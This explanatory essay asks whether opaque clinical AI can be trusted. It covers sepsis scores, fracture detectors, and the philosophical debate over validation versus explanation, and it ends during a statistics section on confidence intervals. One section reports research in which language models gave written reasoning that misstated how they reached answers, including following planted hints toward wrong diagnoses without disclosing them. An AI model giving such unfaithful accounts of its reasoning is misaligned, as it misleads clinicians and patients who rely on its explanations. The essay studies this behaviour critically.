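# Whether clinical AI can be trusted when clinicians cannot check its reasoning

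## What clinicians can and cannot check

Clinical artificial intelligence (AI) is software that uses patterns learned from patient records, medical images or text to help clinicians diagnose disease, estimate risk or choose a treatment. Many of these systems give an answer without showing how they reached it in a way that a clinician could check. Such models are usually called opaque, or "black boxes". They lack an explanation, which is an account of why the model gave a particular output for a particular patient.

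Clinical AI is already part of ordinary care. The US government's office for health technology policy (ASTP, 2025) found that 71% of hospitals used predictive AI built into their electronic records in 2024. In the American Medical Association's *2026 Physician Survey on Augmented Intelligence* (2026), over 80% of physicians said they used AI at work, mostly for documentation and summaries.

### Image readers, risk scores and language models

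Image readers are the largest group of authorised products. Applied Radiation Oncology's *Radiology AI Tools Dominate Latest FDA Device Approvals* (2026) counted 1,039 imaging tools on the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) list of AI devices, nearly 80% of the total. One example is BoneView, a fracture detector from the French company Gleamer. According to the summary Gleamer filed with the FDA in 2023, the software returns a copy of the X-ray with a rectangle around each suspected fracture, solid if the finding is definite and dotted if it is doubtful. The clinician learns where to look and roughly how strong the signal was, but not what in the image produced that signal.

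Risk scores estimate how likely a patient is to have or develop a condition. Hospitals use the Epic Sepsis Model, from the medical records company Epic Systems, to look for early signs of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection that damages the organs. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* (Tuttle, Maas and colleagues, 2026) describes the model's second version, which combines 66 features from the patient's record into a score from 0 to 100 and recalculates it every 15 minutes. When the score passes a threshold the health system has chosen, the clinician gets an alert. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) reports Epic's count of some 731 hospitals using this version by August 2025.

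Language models, which generate prose after training on very large amounts of text, came into medicine later and spread faster. The most widely used clinical service in the US is OpenEvidence, which searches the medical literature and answers questions with links to papers and guidelines. Harvard Medical School's *First Large-Scale Study Shows How Doctors Use AI in Medicine* (2026) reports that it grew from 355 monthly users in January 2024 to 703,265 in June 2026. About half of the queries concerned clinical decisions, and many were outside the user's own field. TechTarget's *AI-based clinical intelligence is all the rage. But who is using it?* reports that about 70% of surgeons' queries were on non-surgical topics, and that three of the study's co-authors work for OpenEvidence. Doctors also use other chatbots, some without their hospital's permission, according to Ruprecht's *5 ways your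 doctor may be using AI chatbots* (CNN, 2026). All of these tools give the clinician fluent text, often with reasons, so they look like the least opaque systems of all.

### Why the reasoning is hidden

The obstacle people usually have in mind is complexity, which Quinn, Jacobs and colleagues (2020) call intrinsic opacity in *The Three Ghosts of Medical AI*. A deep neural network, the type of model behind BoneView and many other image readers, passes the pixels through a very large number of learned numerical connections. Most of the intermediate quantities match no concept that a radiologist would use, so handing over all the numbers would not help. Abgrall, Holder and colleagues (2024), in *Should AI models be explainable to clinicians?*, contrast such models with decision trees and linear regression, where a user can trace how each input changes the output. For complex models, engineers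 often add a post hoc explanation, such as a heat map over the image, which a separate method produces after the output. Experiments are needed to determine whether such explanations are accurate.

Clinicians may be unable to check even a simple model if its developer keeps it secret. The first version of the Epic Sepsis Model was a penalised logistic regression, essentially a weighted sum of items from the record. A clinician with the weights could have worked through it, but Epic kept the model proprietary. The second version is also proprietary, and it is complex because it adds up the results of many decision trees. *Predicting Intensive Care Transfers and Other Unforeseen Events* compares two scores that warn of a hospital patient's decline. Anyone can recompute the Royal College of Physicians' National Early Warning Score, but Epic had not publicly shared the structure, parameters or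 training procedure of its Deterioration Index. According to *Validation of a Proprietary Deterioration Index Model and Performance in Hospitalized Adults*, Epic also does not report how the index performs by race, ethnicity, age or sex. Those missing figures probably matter more than the missing model details to a hospital that is willing to do without an explanation.

Disclosure would end secrecy but would not reduce complexity. It also would not help readers who lack the training to understand a published formula. Burrell (2016), in *How the machine thinks*, lists this technical illiteracy as a separate form of opacity.

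Language models raise a different difficulty because they do supply reasons. Many generate a chain of thought, a series of written steps before the final answer, which looks like a record of how the model reached it. In *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) argue that these steps often do not show how the model reached its answer. They call an explanation faithful if it identifies the factors that caused the output and correctly describes how they combined. In one experiment they review, researchers traced the internal computation of a Claude model as it added 36 and 59. Part of the computation resembled a lookup table for sums of about that size. When asked how it had got the answer, the model described the schoolbook method of carrying digits and did not mention the lookup. Of the 35 medical AI papers in their sample, 14 relied on chains of thought as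 a true account of the model's computation.

In *Faithful or Just Plausible?*, Afolabi, Afolabi and colleagues (2026) gave three commercial models from 2025 100 multiple-choice questions in the style of the US medical licensing examination. Without hints, the models got 86% to 92% right. When the researchers added a hint naming a wrong option, the models chose that option in 74% to 85% of cases. ChatGPT's and Gemini's explanations almost never mentioned the hint, while Claude's mentioned it about half the time. A clinician reading the other explanations would have found a medical argument for a wrong answer, but no mention of the hint that caused it. A referral letter that names the wrong diagnosis might have the same effect, though the researchers tested only blunt, explicit hints.

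Xu, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Right Diagnoses, Decorative Reasoning*, edited details in the questions, such as swapping "acute" for "chronic" or reversing a negation. In 72.9% of these edits, the written steps did not reflect the new detail and the answer stayed the same. Two clinicians reviewed 197 of the edited questions and judged the original answer still defensible in 98.5% of them, so the problem was mostly in the written steps rather than the answers. When asked about chronic mountain sickness, for example, one model wrote steps about the acute form. The 72.9% figure may not apply to the systems clinicians now use, because most of the models tested were small open ones well behind those systems, and the closed models did not expose their steps.

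A model can answer correctly and still give an explanation that does not reflect how it reached the answer. *Right Answer, Wrong Reason* (2026), a paper on language models for clinical decisions, reports that correct answers often came with less faithful explanations than incorrect ones. A clinician can still read the written steps as an argument and judge whether the medicine is sound. This is a worthwhile check on the answer, but it gives little assurance about what the model will do with the next patient.

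### Checking the answer instead

Hidden reasoning matters less when the clinician can soon test the answer another way. When BoneView draws a rectangle around a suspected fracture, the clinician can immediately look at the bone inside it and agree or disagree. The check is weaker where there is no rectangle. By Gleamer's figures for adults, the software did not mark about 7% of the examinations that had a fracture. To catch those, the clinician has to read the whole film as if the software were not there.

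Clinicians can also quickly check some answers from language models. Mint's *OpenEvidence becomes go-to AI assistant for nearly 65% of US doctors* quotes an emergency physician who usually clicks through to the papers that OpenEvidence cites. This takes time and some knowledge of the field, and a surgeon knows less about fields outside surgery.

Other answers can be checked only much later. In 2025 the FDA authorised Allix5, sold as Clairity Breast, which uses an ordinary screening mammogram to estimate the probability that a woman will be diagnosed with breast cancer within five years (FDA, 2025). AuntMinnie's *First Clairity Breast cancer risk score given at BIDMC* reports that a Boston hospital has begun giving patients their scores. A radiologist cannot confirm a score by looking at the mammogram again. The company's founder described the clues in the image as "invisible to the human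 eye" in Fierce Healthcare's *FDA clears first AI tool for breast cancer risk prediction*. Even after five years, one patient's outcome cannot settle whether her score was right, because a woman whose risk really was 3% may still develop cancer. Checking the 3% figure requires the outcomes of a large group of women with similar scores.

Some answers can never be checked in the individual case because they concern what would have happened under a treatment the patient did not get. Quinn and colleagues give an extreme example. A model wrongly rates treatment as futile, the doctors withhold it, the patient does badly, and the outcome seems to confirm the prediction. A milder form of the problem affects the Hypotension Prediction Index, which forecasts a fall in blood pressure from the shape of the arterial pressure wave. Abgrall and colleagues cite it as a useful tool with no straightforward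 physiological explanation. If the anaesthetist acts on the forecast and the pressure holds, either the treatment worked or the forecast was wrong, and nobody can tell which from that patient's record. A randomised trial can compare groups of patients who did and did not get a treatment, but it cannot show what would have happened to a particular patient.

A missing explanation matters most for these delayed and uncheckable answers. Quinn and colleagues describe a model for patients with lung infections that had learned to rate asthmatics as low risk. Asthmatics in the data had done well because hospitals had treated them intensively. Comparing the model's predictions with the recorded outcomes would have revealed no problem. A doctor who could see that asthma was lowering the score would very likely have objected at once.

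### Counting the errors

When clinicians cannot check a model's reasoning, the main alternative is validation, which means measuring how often the model is right on patients it was not built from and whether using it improves care. Counting errors requires a reference standard, the best available judgement of each patient's true condition, but that judgement can be unreliable. For example, Wong and colleagues counted a patient as having sepsis when organ function worsened around the time that clinicians ordered cultures and antibiotics, so the standard depended partly on what the clinicians suspected.

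Suppose a model screens 1,000 patients, 100 of whom have the disease by the reference standard. The model's sensitivity is 90%, meaning it flags 90% of the patients who have the disease. Its specificity is also 90%, meaning it clears 90% of those who do not.

| | Disease present | Disease absent | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model flags the patient | 90 | 90 (false alarms) | 180 |
| Model clears the patient | 10 (missed cases) | 810 | 820 |
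| Total | 100 | 900 | 1,000 |

Of the 180 flagged patients, 90 are ill, so the positive predictive value, the chance that a flag is right, is 50%. The negative predictive value, the chance that a cleared patient does not have the disease, is 810 / 820, or about 99%.

A clinician with one flagged patient needs the positive predictive value, which depends heavily on how common the disease is. If 10 patients in the 1,000 were ill instead of 100, the same model would flag 9 of them along with 99 healthy people, and a flag would be right about 8% of the time. Sepsis alerts have this problem. In the hospitals that Tuttle and colleagues studied, sepsis occurred in 3.3% of stays. At the alert threshold they used, sensitivity was 62% and specificity was 87.6%, but the positive predictive value was 14.5%, or six false alerts for every true one. When they judged the scores hour by hour instead of using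 the peak score for each stay, the positive predictive value fell to about 4%. Wong and colleagues found positive predictive values between 13% and 26% across four health systems.

Sensitivity and specificity also depend on the threshold for a positive result, and raising one usually lowers the other. If both solid and dotted rectangles count as positive, BoneView's sensitivity in adults is 92.8% and its specificity is 81.1%. If only solid ones count, sensitivity falls to 84.1% and specificity rises to 93.2%. The software is the same in both cases, so whoever sets the threshold is choosing between more false positives and more false negatives.

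If a model outputs probabilities, another measure is calibration, which is how closely those probabilities match observed frequencies. Of the patients to whom a well-calibrated model gives a 20% risk, about 20% turn out to have the condition. The FDA requires evidence of calibration for Allix5 across the whole range of expected risks. Calibration is not enough by itself, because a model that gave every woman the average risk would be well calibrated overall but could not distinguish women at higher risk from those at lower risk. The Epic score looks like a percentage but is not a probability. After local tuning at each site, the threshold that identified 60% of sepsis cases was 14 at the University of Michigan and 37 at Emory Healthcare.

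Obtaining these figures doesn't require knowing how a model works, but the figures describe groups. A clinician who sees one of the 180 flagged patients in the table cannot tell from the error rate whether that patient is one of the 90 false alarms. An accurate explanation might help. This raises two questions. The first is whether a clinician can be justified in trusting a model whose reasoning stays hidden. On the validation view, adequate testing is enough, while on the explanation view, the clinician also needs an explanation. The second is whether a tolerable error rate, an agreed limit on how often and in what ways a system may be wrong, can substitute for an explanation.

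## The argument over whether proven reliability is enough

Holm (2023), in *On the Justified Use of AI Decision Support in Evidence-Based Medicine*, gave the validation view and the explanation view their names. Both are claims about when a clinician is justified in using an opaque model's output. The reasoning behind the validation view runs roughly as follows:

1. Medicine accepts drugs and devices that have passed established tests of safety and reliability, even when nobody can explain how they work.
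2. An opaque model can pass tests of the same standard.
3. So a clinician is justified in using the output of a model that has passed, without an explanation of that output.

The explanation view starts from what clinicians owe their patients:

1. Good care requires a clinician to judge how the evidence applies to a particular patient, and to discuss the reasons for a recommendation with that patient.
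2. A clinician who has only an output and an error rate cannot do this properly.
3. So the clinician also needs an explanation of why the model produced the output.

In Holm's wording, validation is sufficient on the first view, and an explanation is necessary on the second. The two views conflict over any validated model that nobody can explain. Both would be false if validation were not enough and what was also needed were something other than an explanation of the output.

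Philosophers and clinicians remain divided. Blackman and Veerapen's *On the practical, ethical, and legal necessity of clinical Artificial Intelligence explainability* (2025) reviewed 34 papers spanning six years and found no consensus or trend towards one. Mattioli and Pelillo's *Scientific Explanations in Health Sciences* (2026) still describes the debate as open.

### The comparison with drugs

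The best-known defence of the validation view comes from the ethicist Alex John London. *The Virtues of Interpretable Medical AI* (Hatherley, Sparrow and Howard, 2023) recounts his 2019 observation that doctors prescribed aspirin for pain for nearly a century before anyone understood how it worked. They have used lithium to stabilise mood for half a century, and its mechanism is still uncertain. London concluded that careful testing matters more than explanation where causal knowledge is patchy, as it often is in medicine. He called a blanket preference for simpler models a "lethal prejudice" because it leads to deaths if those models are less accurate.

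London also argued that explanations can do harm. In a passage that Blackman and Veerapen quote, London describes how surgeons long preferred radical mastectomy for breast cancer because they believed removing as much tissue as possible would make recurrence less likely. Clinical trials eventually showed this theory was false. Another paper in the review gives the example of drugs that doctors prescribed after heart attacks to prevent abnormal heart rhythms, but which increased deaths from those rhythms. In both cases, a doctor could have given the patient a clear and plausible reason for the treatment.

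These examples show that a treatment can be justified even if nobody knows how it works, but they are less helpful for deciding how much testing a model needs. Patients respond differently to lithium, but the tablet's chemistry is the same in every hospital. A model's inputs, however, depend on the local scanner and on how staff take images and record diagnoses. Distribution shift is a difference between the conditions in which a model was tested and those in which it is used. Blackman and Veerapen's review includes the objection that such a shift can badly damage performance, even at another hospital in the same city.

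Theunissen and Browning (2022), in *Putting explainable AI in context*, describe a Google system that looked for diabetic eye disease in retinal photographs. It was about 90% accurate after training on sharp, well-lit, centred images. In real clinics, many photographs were blurred, dark or off-centre, and the system was much less effective or could not read them at all. Risk scores are also sensitive to where they are used. The Epic sepsis score, for example, needed very different thresholds at two sites. Software versions matter too. Epic's second sepsis model is a different kind of model from its first, so a trial of one would provide little evidence about the other.

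Drugs and simple devices can also surprise their users. Theunissen and Browning note that rare blood clots were discovered after two COVID-19 vaccines went into use. They also describe how pulse oximeters, which estimate blood oxygen through the skin of a finger, often read too high in people with darker skin. Models therefore differ from drugs and simple devices in degree, which supports more testing, repeated at new sites and after updates, but does not obviously support a demand for explanations. Blackman and Veerapen point out that a rational-looking explanation can accompany a wrong answer. An explanation might sometimes expose a shift early, for instance by showing that a model was responding to a mark left by one scanner, but only testing could establish how often it would.

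Another objection to the drug comparison concerns the individual patient. A doctor who prescribes lithium knows which facts about the patient favour it, and can notice that the trials included few people of the patient's age or ethnicity. A doctor using an opaque model doesn't know which facts influenced its output. Blackman and Veerapen reply that a clinician can compare the patient with the people in the model's training data. This is a fair reply if the developer publishes that information, but Epic, as noted above, publishes no breakdown by patient group for its Deterioration Index.

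The comparison with drugs also sets a higher standard than its supporters sometimes acknowledge. Drug trials usually measure what happens to patients, while many validation studies measure only how often a model agrees with a reference standard. Hatherley and colleagues cite the philosopher Thomas Grote's point that greater diagnostic accuracy does not establish that patients' health improves. Clinicians may ignore a correct output, misread it or act on it badly. Anyone who defends an opaque model by analogy with lithium should therefore want a trial of the model in use, not just a good sensitivity figure.

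### What a reliable process can justify

Durán and Jongsma (2021), in *Who is afraid of black box algorithms?*, base the validation view on reliabilism, the position in the theory of knowledge that a belief is justified if it comes from a process that usually gives true results. People rely on their eyesight in this way without knowing optics. Durán and Jongsma apply the idea to software and call it computational reliabilism. In their example, staff are justified in believing that a chemotherapy dose is right because the system that calculated it gets doses right most of the time.

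Staff need some way to tell that the system is reliable, and Durán and Jongsma accept four kinds of evidence:

- **Verification and validation.** Developers compare the program's solutions with known solutions, and its outputs with experimental data.
- **Robustness analysis.** Researchers check whether a result reflects core features of the model or is only an artefact, for example of a poor simplification.
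- **A history of successes and failures.** The record covers methods of designing, coding and running such systems.
- **Expert knowledge.** Specialists evaluate the system and judge whether its results make sense.

Durán and Jongsma add transparency, meaning tools that reveal something of a model's inner workings, as a further sign of reliability, but not a sufficient one. If a second program draws a heat map to show which parts of an X-ray influenced an opaque image reader, the clinician has to trust that program too, and its workings are also opaque. They are not quite consistent about transparency, because they present computational reliabilism as an approach that does not require it but later call it necessary. The rest of their argument fits the first statement better.

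Their definition also leaves open how reliable a system must be. Formally, they say only that a reliable system's next results are more likely to be trustworthy than those of an unreliable system that had been right by luck, which sets no limit on errors. Only about one in seven of the sepsis alerts described above was right in the hospitals that Tuttle and colleagues studied, so an alert cannot justify believing that the patient has sepsis, only that the patient's risk is about four times the average. Whether an opaque model justifies a belief therefore depends on what the clinician takes its output to mean.

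Reliability also depends on where a system is used. Durán and Jongsma note that Watson for Oncology, an IBM system that recommended cancer treatments, was not equally reliable at Memorial Sloan Kettering in New York and at the Rigshospitalet in Copenhagen. A doctor in Copenhagen could not have safely assumed that results from New York applied there.

Having good reason to believe a model's prediction does not settle how to act on it. Durán and Jongsma describe a model that detects a raised risk of sepsis in a premature baby. For safety, some doctors would give antibiotics immediately, while others would wait for symptoms because antibiotics have side effects and the baby may never develop the infection. Both groups can accept the same prediction. Durán and Jongsma conclude that reliability is necessary but not sufficient for acting on a result. Holm, who is on the other side of the debate,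 agrees and gives the example of a patient named Hannah, who might reject an effective treatment because it would end an activity she values. An error rate, however low, does not measure which outcomes matter to her.

### Shared decisions and the need for reasons

Bjerring and Busch, in *Artificial intelligence and patient-centered decision making*, start from the view that doctors have a duty to follow a model that outperforms them. They argue that a general practitioner who is unsure about a scan should adopt the opinion of an expert in reading scans, and that a system better than the expert would take over the expert's role. Assuming for the sake of argument that such systems will exist, they worry that following one would conflict with patient-centred medicine, in which doctor and patient share information and deliberate together.

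Holm retells their main example, in which an opaque system ranks treatments for a woman with breast cancer, lists the expected side effects, and puts the removal of both breasts first. Her doctor knows that the system is very accurate but cannot tell her why it rates this operation above the alternatives. Holm argues that the doctor is missing a central piece of information. The woman has to weigh a drastic operation against milder ones, and a ranking without reasons does little to help her compare them.

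Durán and Jongsma answer this type of objection by separating opacity from lack of choice. They argue that a system that offers only one treatment threatens the patient's autonomy whether or not anyone can explain the system. One that ranks several treatments leaves room for discussion, especially if the doctor or the system also explains the risks and side effects. On their account, the doctor must be able to explain what each treatment would mean for the patient, but doesn't need to be able to explain the algorithm. Other writers in Blackman and Veerapen's review add that informed consent has never required a patient to understand mechanisms, only risks and benefits.

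This reply works well when the doctor has independent grounds for the recommendation. If the woman carries a gene that makes a second cancer likely, the doctor can explain the operation without mentioning the model's reasoning. The reply is much weaker when the ranking is surprising and the doctor knows of no medical reason for it. The woman would then need to know how patients like her fared after this operation compared with a milder one. Because nobody can observe both outcomes in one patient, that comparison would have to come from randomised trials or studies that come close to them. The example therefore assumes a degree of validation that would be very hard to achieve for a system that ranks treatments.

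Blackman and Veerapen argue more generally that doctors do not need a model's explanations. A doctor with enough other knowledge to choose a treatment can explain the choice from that knowledge, they say, and a doctor without it could not assess the model's explanation anyway. Many real cases fall between the two. An accurate explanation would help a doctor who knows too little to choose a treatment unaided but enough to notice that the model has ignored an earlier operation or an allergy.

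Some writers base the case for explanations on respect for patients. Blackman and Veerapen quote the argument that a doctor who can explain an upsetting diagnosis gives the patient some dignity and may prevent denial that delays treatment. Defenders of this position can still allow a doctor to use an opaque model if the doctor can confirm its answer independently. That exception covers much of medicine. For example, if a model flags a shadow on a scan and a biopsy finds cancer, the doctor can explain the diagnosis from the biopsy.

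Blackman and Veerapen also point out that doctors often have no explanation to give. By one estimate they cite, as many as two in three patients have a symptom their doctors cannot explain in biomedical terms. Doctors call a condition idiopathic when they do not know its cause, and they reach some diagnoses only by ruling out everything else. Patients accept care on these terms, but a doctor who diagnoses by exclusion can still say which conditions the tests ruled out and why, and an opaque output does not provide that information.

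It is unclear whether anyone can supply the explanations that the explanation view requires. Critics say that post hoc explanations are rationalisations, which may not match what the model did. Holm replies that science often explains through simplification. The ideal gas law falsely treats molecules as points that do not attract one another, yet it helps people understand how real gases behave. A simplified account of a model might help in the same way. However, the gas law is accepted because it predicts measurements within known limits, and Holm concedes that explanations of AI do not yet meet the standards of validated scientific models. The explanation view therefore also depends on validation, since someone must show that the explanations are accurate.

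### Models that clinicians can follow

A hospital could avoid the problem by choosing a model simple enough for clinicians to follow. Hatherley and colleagues defend this choice even when the simpler model is somewhat less accurate. They argue that a less accurate model may sometimes do patients more good, because a model's benefit depends on how clinicians use its output. They do not propose banning opaque systems.

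Hatherley and colleagues give several reasons against trading interpretability for accuracy. Some clinicians want a system only to draw attention to a suspicious area, and may then care more about why it chose that area than about its overall accuracy. Clinicians may also refuse to use a system they do not understand, in which case its accuracy has no benefit. Hatherley and colleagues cite research on algorithm aversion, the tendency to reject an algorithm's advice even when following it would give better results. Users are more prone to it when they have relevant expertise, have seen the algorithm make a mistake or find it opaque. Finally, they report the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin's argument that the trade-off is often a myth. Rudin finds that simple models can perform about as well as deep networks when the data consist of meaningful items, as medical records often do.

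Blackman and Veerapen respond that requiring explainability can never improve the best achievable performance, and may reduce it, because explainable algorithms are a subset of all the algorithms that could perform a task. This is correct, but it concerns the best algorithm that could exist. Developers have limited data and choose among the models they manage to build, and a simple model whose faults they can see and correct may perform better than the alternatives. The best explainable algorithm could also equal the best overall, as Rudin claims it does for many tasks. A hospital can check by testing explainable and unexplainable models on its own patients.

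Like supporters of the validation view, Hatherley and colleagues judge models by their effects on patients' health. They value understanding largely because it may improve those effects. Their main argument against using an opaque model would therefore fail if a trial found that patients did better with it.

### Relying on a tool and trusting a person

The word "trust", used in much of this debate, has at least two meanings. Holm draws on a standard philosophical distinction between trust as mere reliability and genuine trust. People rely on a thermometer because it usually gives the right temperature, but they trust a doctor partly because they believe the doctor means well by them. A doctor who knowingly misleads a patient betrays the patient, rather than just disappointing them as a faulty thermometer would. Holm argues that an AI system cannot have the right motives, so nobody can genuinely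 trust it, however accurate it is.

Mattioli and Pelillo report that Stephen Holland and David Stocks draw a finer distinction. Patients rely on doctors to apply ordinary professional standards. When a decision is uncertain and they are vulnerable, patients also need specific trust, the belief that the doctor will consider their individual needs. They usually reserve general trust, an unconditional sense of safety, for situations of deep vulnerability. Validation can give grounds for reliance, but no error rate can show that a system will consider a patient's individual needs in Holland and Stocks's sense.

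Calling a model "trustworthy" can properly mean only that it is reliable for a stated task in stated conditions. Genuine trust applies to the people around the model: the clinician who decides when to use it, the hospital that bought it and the company that reports its failures. A patient may have good reason to rely on a model but not to trust the company that sells it, or the reverse.

Mattioli and Pelillo think that opacity can damage these relationships. Patients have to trust their doctor's use of the system, and the doctor needs good reason to believe the system is sound. They argue that accuracy alone is not a good enough reason, and that an explanation which sounds right but misdescribes the model may create misplaced confidence. The objection to misleading explanations counts against many existing ones. The claim about accuracy depends on what else the doctor knows. A doctor who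 has seen good results from the same hospital, and knows that someone will report any decline, has grounds for reliance beyond a single accuracy figure.

### Whether people apply a double standard

Defenders of opaque models question why patients should demand more transparency from software than they accept from doctors, whose reasoning is also opaque. An experienced doctor may sense that a patient is seriously ill before being able to say why. Hatherley and colleagues quote the philosopher John Zerilli and co-authors, who observe that people are often wrong about their real motives and make up reasons afterwards.

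Critics answer that patients and colleagues can question a doctor and hold the doctor responsible. Durán and Jongsma note that a doctor who makes a mistake has to explain how it happened and answer for it. The doctor's account can be useful even if it doesn't describe what went on in the doctor's brain. Hatherley and colleagues distinguish an explanation, which describes how someone reached a judgement, from a justification, which gives reasons why the judgement is a good one. A colleague who asks "Why not a scan first?" mostly wants a justification. The colleague can check the doctor's answer against the patient's record, and the doctor may reconsider.

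The contrast is less sharp with language models, because users can question them too and get justifications. The experiments by Afolabi and colleagues, described above, showed that these justifications can omit the hint that caused the answer. People's justifications can have similar omissions. But a language model lacks responsibility, because it has no licence to lose and no patients who can hold it to what it said.

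Durán and Jongsma reply that doctors remain responsible when they use an opaque system, just as they do when they use MRI scanners without being able to explain fully how the machines work. Blackman and Veerapen, who are otherwise on the same side, reject this comparison because the radiologists who interpret the scans understand the physics. They instead compare opaque models with clinical guidelines. About half of guideline recommendations rest on expert opinion alone, yet doctors consult them, weigh them against the patient's circumstances and remain responsible for the decision. But a guideline usually states which patients it applies to, so a doctor can see when it doesn't fit, while an opaque model may give no such sign. Legal responsibility for a model's errors is a separate question.

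Double standards also run in the other direction. Few doctors have had their diagnoses scored against a reference standard on thousands of cases, which is routine for a model. If hospitals measured both, patients could compare their error rates directly, although people may not tolerate the same rate from each. A fault in a model used by hundreds of hospitals can affect patients in all of them at once, whereas one doctor's blind spot affects only that doctor's patients. This difference justifies testing and monitoring models more strictly, but it does not show that each output needs an explanation.

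### Explaining the system instead of the output

Theunissen and Browning reject both of Holm's options. They argue that a clinician most needs a reason to think the system suits the work at hand, and that neither accuracy scores nor post hoc explanations provide one. They call this an institutional explanation. It covers how the developers built and tested the system, which patients and conditions it suits, what values influenced its design and how often someone will audit it.

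Their example is a model that detects skin cancer from photographs. A dermatologist can know that it learned from images of skin, much as dermatologists do, and that most of those images showed light skin. The dermatologist then has reason to rely on it for some patients and be wary with others, even without knowing why it labelled a particular mole as cancer.

The model that rated asthmatics with lung infections as low risk, described above, is a harder test. In London's view, which Theunissen and Browning develop, the model correctly predicted what it had been trained to predict, which was how patients fare with the care they normally receive. Theunissen and Browning add that a typical post hoc explanation would have named asthma as the most important factor and left the doctors as puzzled as before. The doctors needed to know that the predictions assumed usual care.

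This seems right about what would have resolved the puzzle, but it understates how useful an explanation could have been as a warning. A hospital that used the score to decide whom to send home would have endangered patients with asthma, and a doctor who saw asthma listed as protective would at least have asked questions. An institutional explanation helps only if its writers already know about the problem, while explanations of individual outputs can reveal problems that nobody thought to look for.

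One of the paper's authors heard about a patient who received neither kind of explanation. She had finished a gruelling course of chemotherapy, and her cancer was gone. Her doctors told her that a model predicted a much lower chance of recurrence if she had another round. They could not say how developers had trained the model, which cancers it handled best, what factors it used or when anyone had last evaluated it, but they pressed her to accept anyway. Most of this missing information concerned the system rather than her own result. With it, she could have judged how heavily to weigh the prediction against the misery of further treatment.

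Institutional explanations also need updating. Early in the COVID-19 pandemic, many hospitals used an Epic model to predict which patients would get worse, although nobody had independently tested it for that purpose. Theunissen and Browning consider this defensible at first, because hospitals had little else to guide them. But they argue that eight months later, after the virus, the patients and the treatments had all changed, hospitals could no longer justify relying on the model without independent tests.

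Theunissen and Browning's position is close to a demanding version of the validation view. The main difference is that they want the clinician to know enough about a model's validation tests to see when they do not apply. As Holm states the validation view, a clinician is justified in relying on a model that has passed the right tests, even if the clinician has never heard of them. Theunissen and Browning's demand is reasonable and usually easier to meet than explaining each output of a deep network. But it relies on developers to disclose unflattering facts about their own products, and a clinician who knows about the tests still cannot tell from them which of 180 flagged patients are false alarms.

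### Which decisions each argument covers

The argument from validation is strongest when a model reports a fact that the clinician can soon check. When BoneView draws a rectangle on an X-ray, the doctor can look at the bone there, and an explanation of why the software chose that spot would add little. The argument also applies to many urgent decisions. Holm limits the demand for explanations to decisions that doctor and patient ought to share, and accepts that validated accuracy may be enough in some other cases. A sepsis alert about an unconscious patient may be one such case, particularly since the alert should lead to an examination before any treatment.

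Risk scores are a more complicated case. A woman with a high score from Clairity Breast has to decide whether to have extra scans. Good calibration gives her reason to trust the score, and her doctor can discuss the benefits and harms of scanning without knowing what in the mammogram raised it. She may also ask whether she can do anything to lower her risk. An unexplained score does not help answer that, although other medical evidence might.

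The argument for requiring explanations is strongest when a model recommends serious, irreversible treatment, where the patient's values matter most and validation is hardest to obtain. The model's reasons matter less if the doctor can defend the recommendation on other medical grounds. Otherwise, a low average error rate is a weak basis for asking a patient to accept a treatment such as a double mastectomy.

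When clinical AI is autonomous, its output takes effect before any clinician has reviewed the case, so no clinician can supply other grounds for the decision. Blackman and Veerapen find the arguments against opaque systems convincing here, mainly for reasons of fairness and fundamental rights, but not where a clinician makes the decision. If a system denied someone an intensive care bed, that person or the family would have a strong claim to know why and to appeal. The claim is weaker for an autonomous screening test that refers people to a specialist, because the specialist can correct a false alarm. People whom the test wrongly clears don't get that second examination, so their protection depends almost entirely on accurate measurement of how often the test misses cases.

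## What testing can prove about an error rate

A measured error rate comes from a sample of patients, and another sample would give a different figure. Statisticians express this uncertainty as a confidence interval, a range of true rates compatible with the result. A 95% interval comes from a method whose intervals contain the true rate in about 95 of every 100 tests. The calculation uses only the number of cases and errors, so it is the same for an opaque model as for a transparent one.

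### From a clean test to an upper bound

The simplest case is a test with no errors. Suppose a model's true error rate is p and the cases are independent of one another. The chance that the model gets one case right is 1 − p, so the chance that it gets all n cases right is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which a clean result would have had only a 5% chance:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p, so np is about 3 and the upper bound on p is about 3/n.

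This is the rule of three, which Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) recommended to surgeons in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*. Some surgeons were claiming no deaths or complications in their series of keyhole operations. By this rule, a surgeon with no deaths in 100 operations can rule out only a death rate above about 3%.

A single error in the test raises the upper bound on the error rate from about 3/n to about 4.7/n, so the test needs over 1.5 times as many cases to support the same claim.

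| Claim about the error rate | Cases needed with no errors | Cases needed with one error |
|---|---|---|
| Below 10% | about 30 | about 47 |
| Below 1% | about 300 | about 470 |
| Below 1 in 1,000 | about 3,000 | about 4,700 |
| Below 1 in 10,000 | about 30,000 | about 47,000 |

With more errors, the lower end of the interval becomes informative too. Suppose a model misses 20 of 200 ill patients, or 10%. A common method, the Wilson interval, keeps every true rate p for which the observed 10% lies within 1.96 standard errors of p. The standard error is √(p(1 − p)/n), where n is the number of ill patients. Here the interval runs from 6.6% to 14.9%, which is barely enough evidence for a hospital that requires a miss rate below 15% and not enough for one that requires a rate below 10%. Halving the width of the interval takes about four times as many ill patients.

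### Which patients count

Sensitivity is measured only on people who have the disease, so the precision of the estimate depends on how many of them the test included. In the earlier table of 1,000 patients, the model missed 10 of 100 ill patients and raised false alarms for 90 of 900 healthy ones. Both rates are 10%, but the interval for misses runs from 5.5% to 17.4%, and the interval for false alarms from 8.2% to 12.1%. If only 10 of the 1,000 had been ill and the model had found them all, its true miss rate could still be as high as 26%, however many healthy people were tested.

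*Foretell Ovary* tested an algorithm that looks for ovarian cancer in blood samples on 24 women with invasive cancer and 145 without cancer. Samples this small gave a margin of error of about 15 percentage points either way on sensitivity and about 5 on specificity. Only seven of the cancers were at stage I, when finding them would matter most. Even if the algorithm detected all seven, it could still miss a third of stage I cancers in general.

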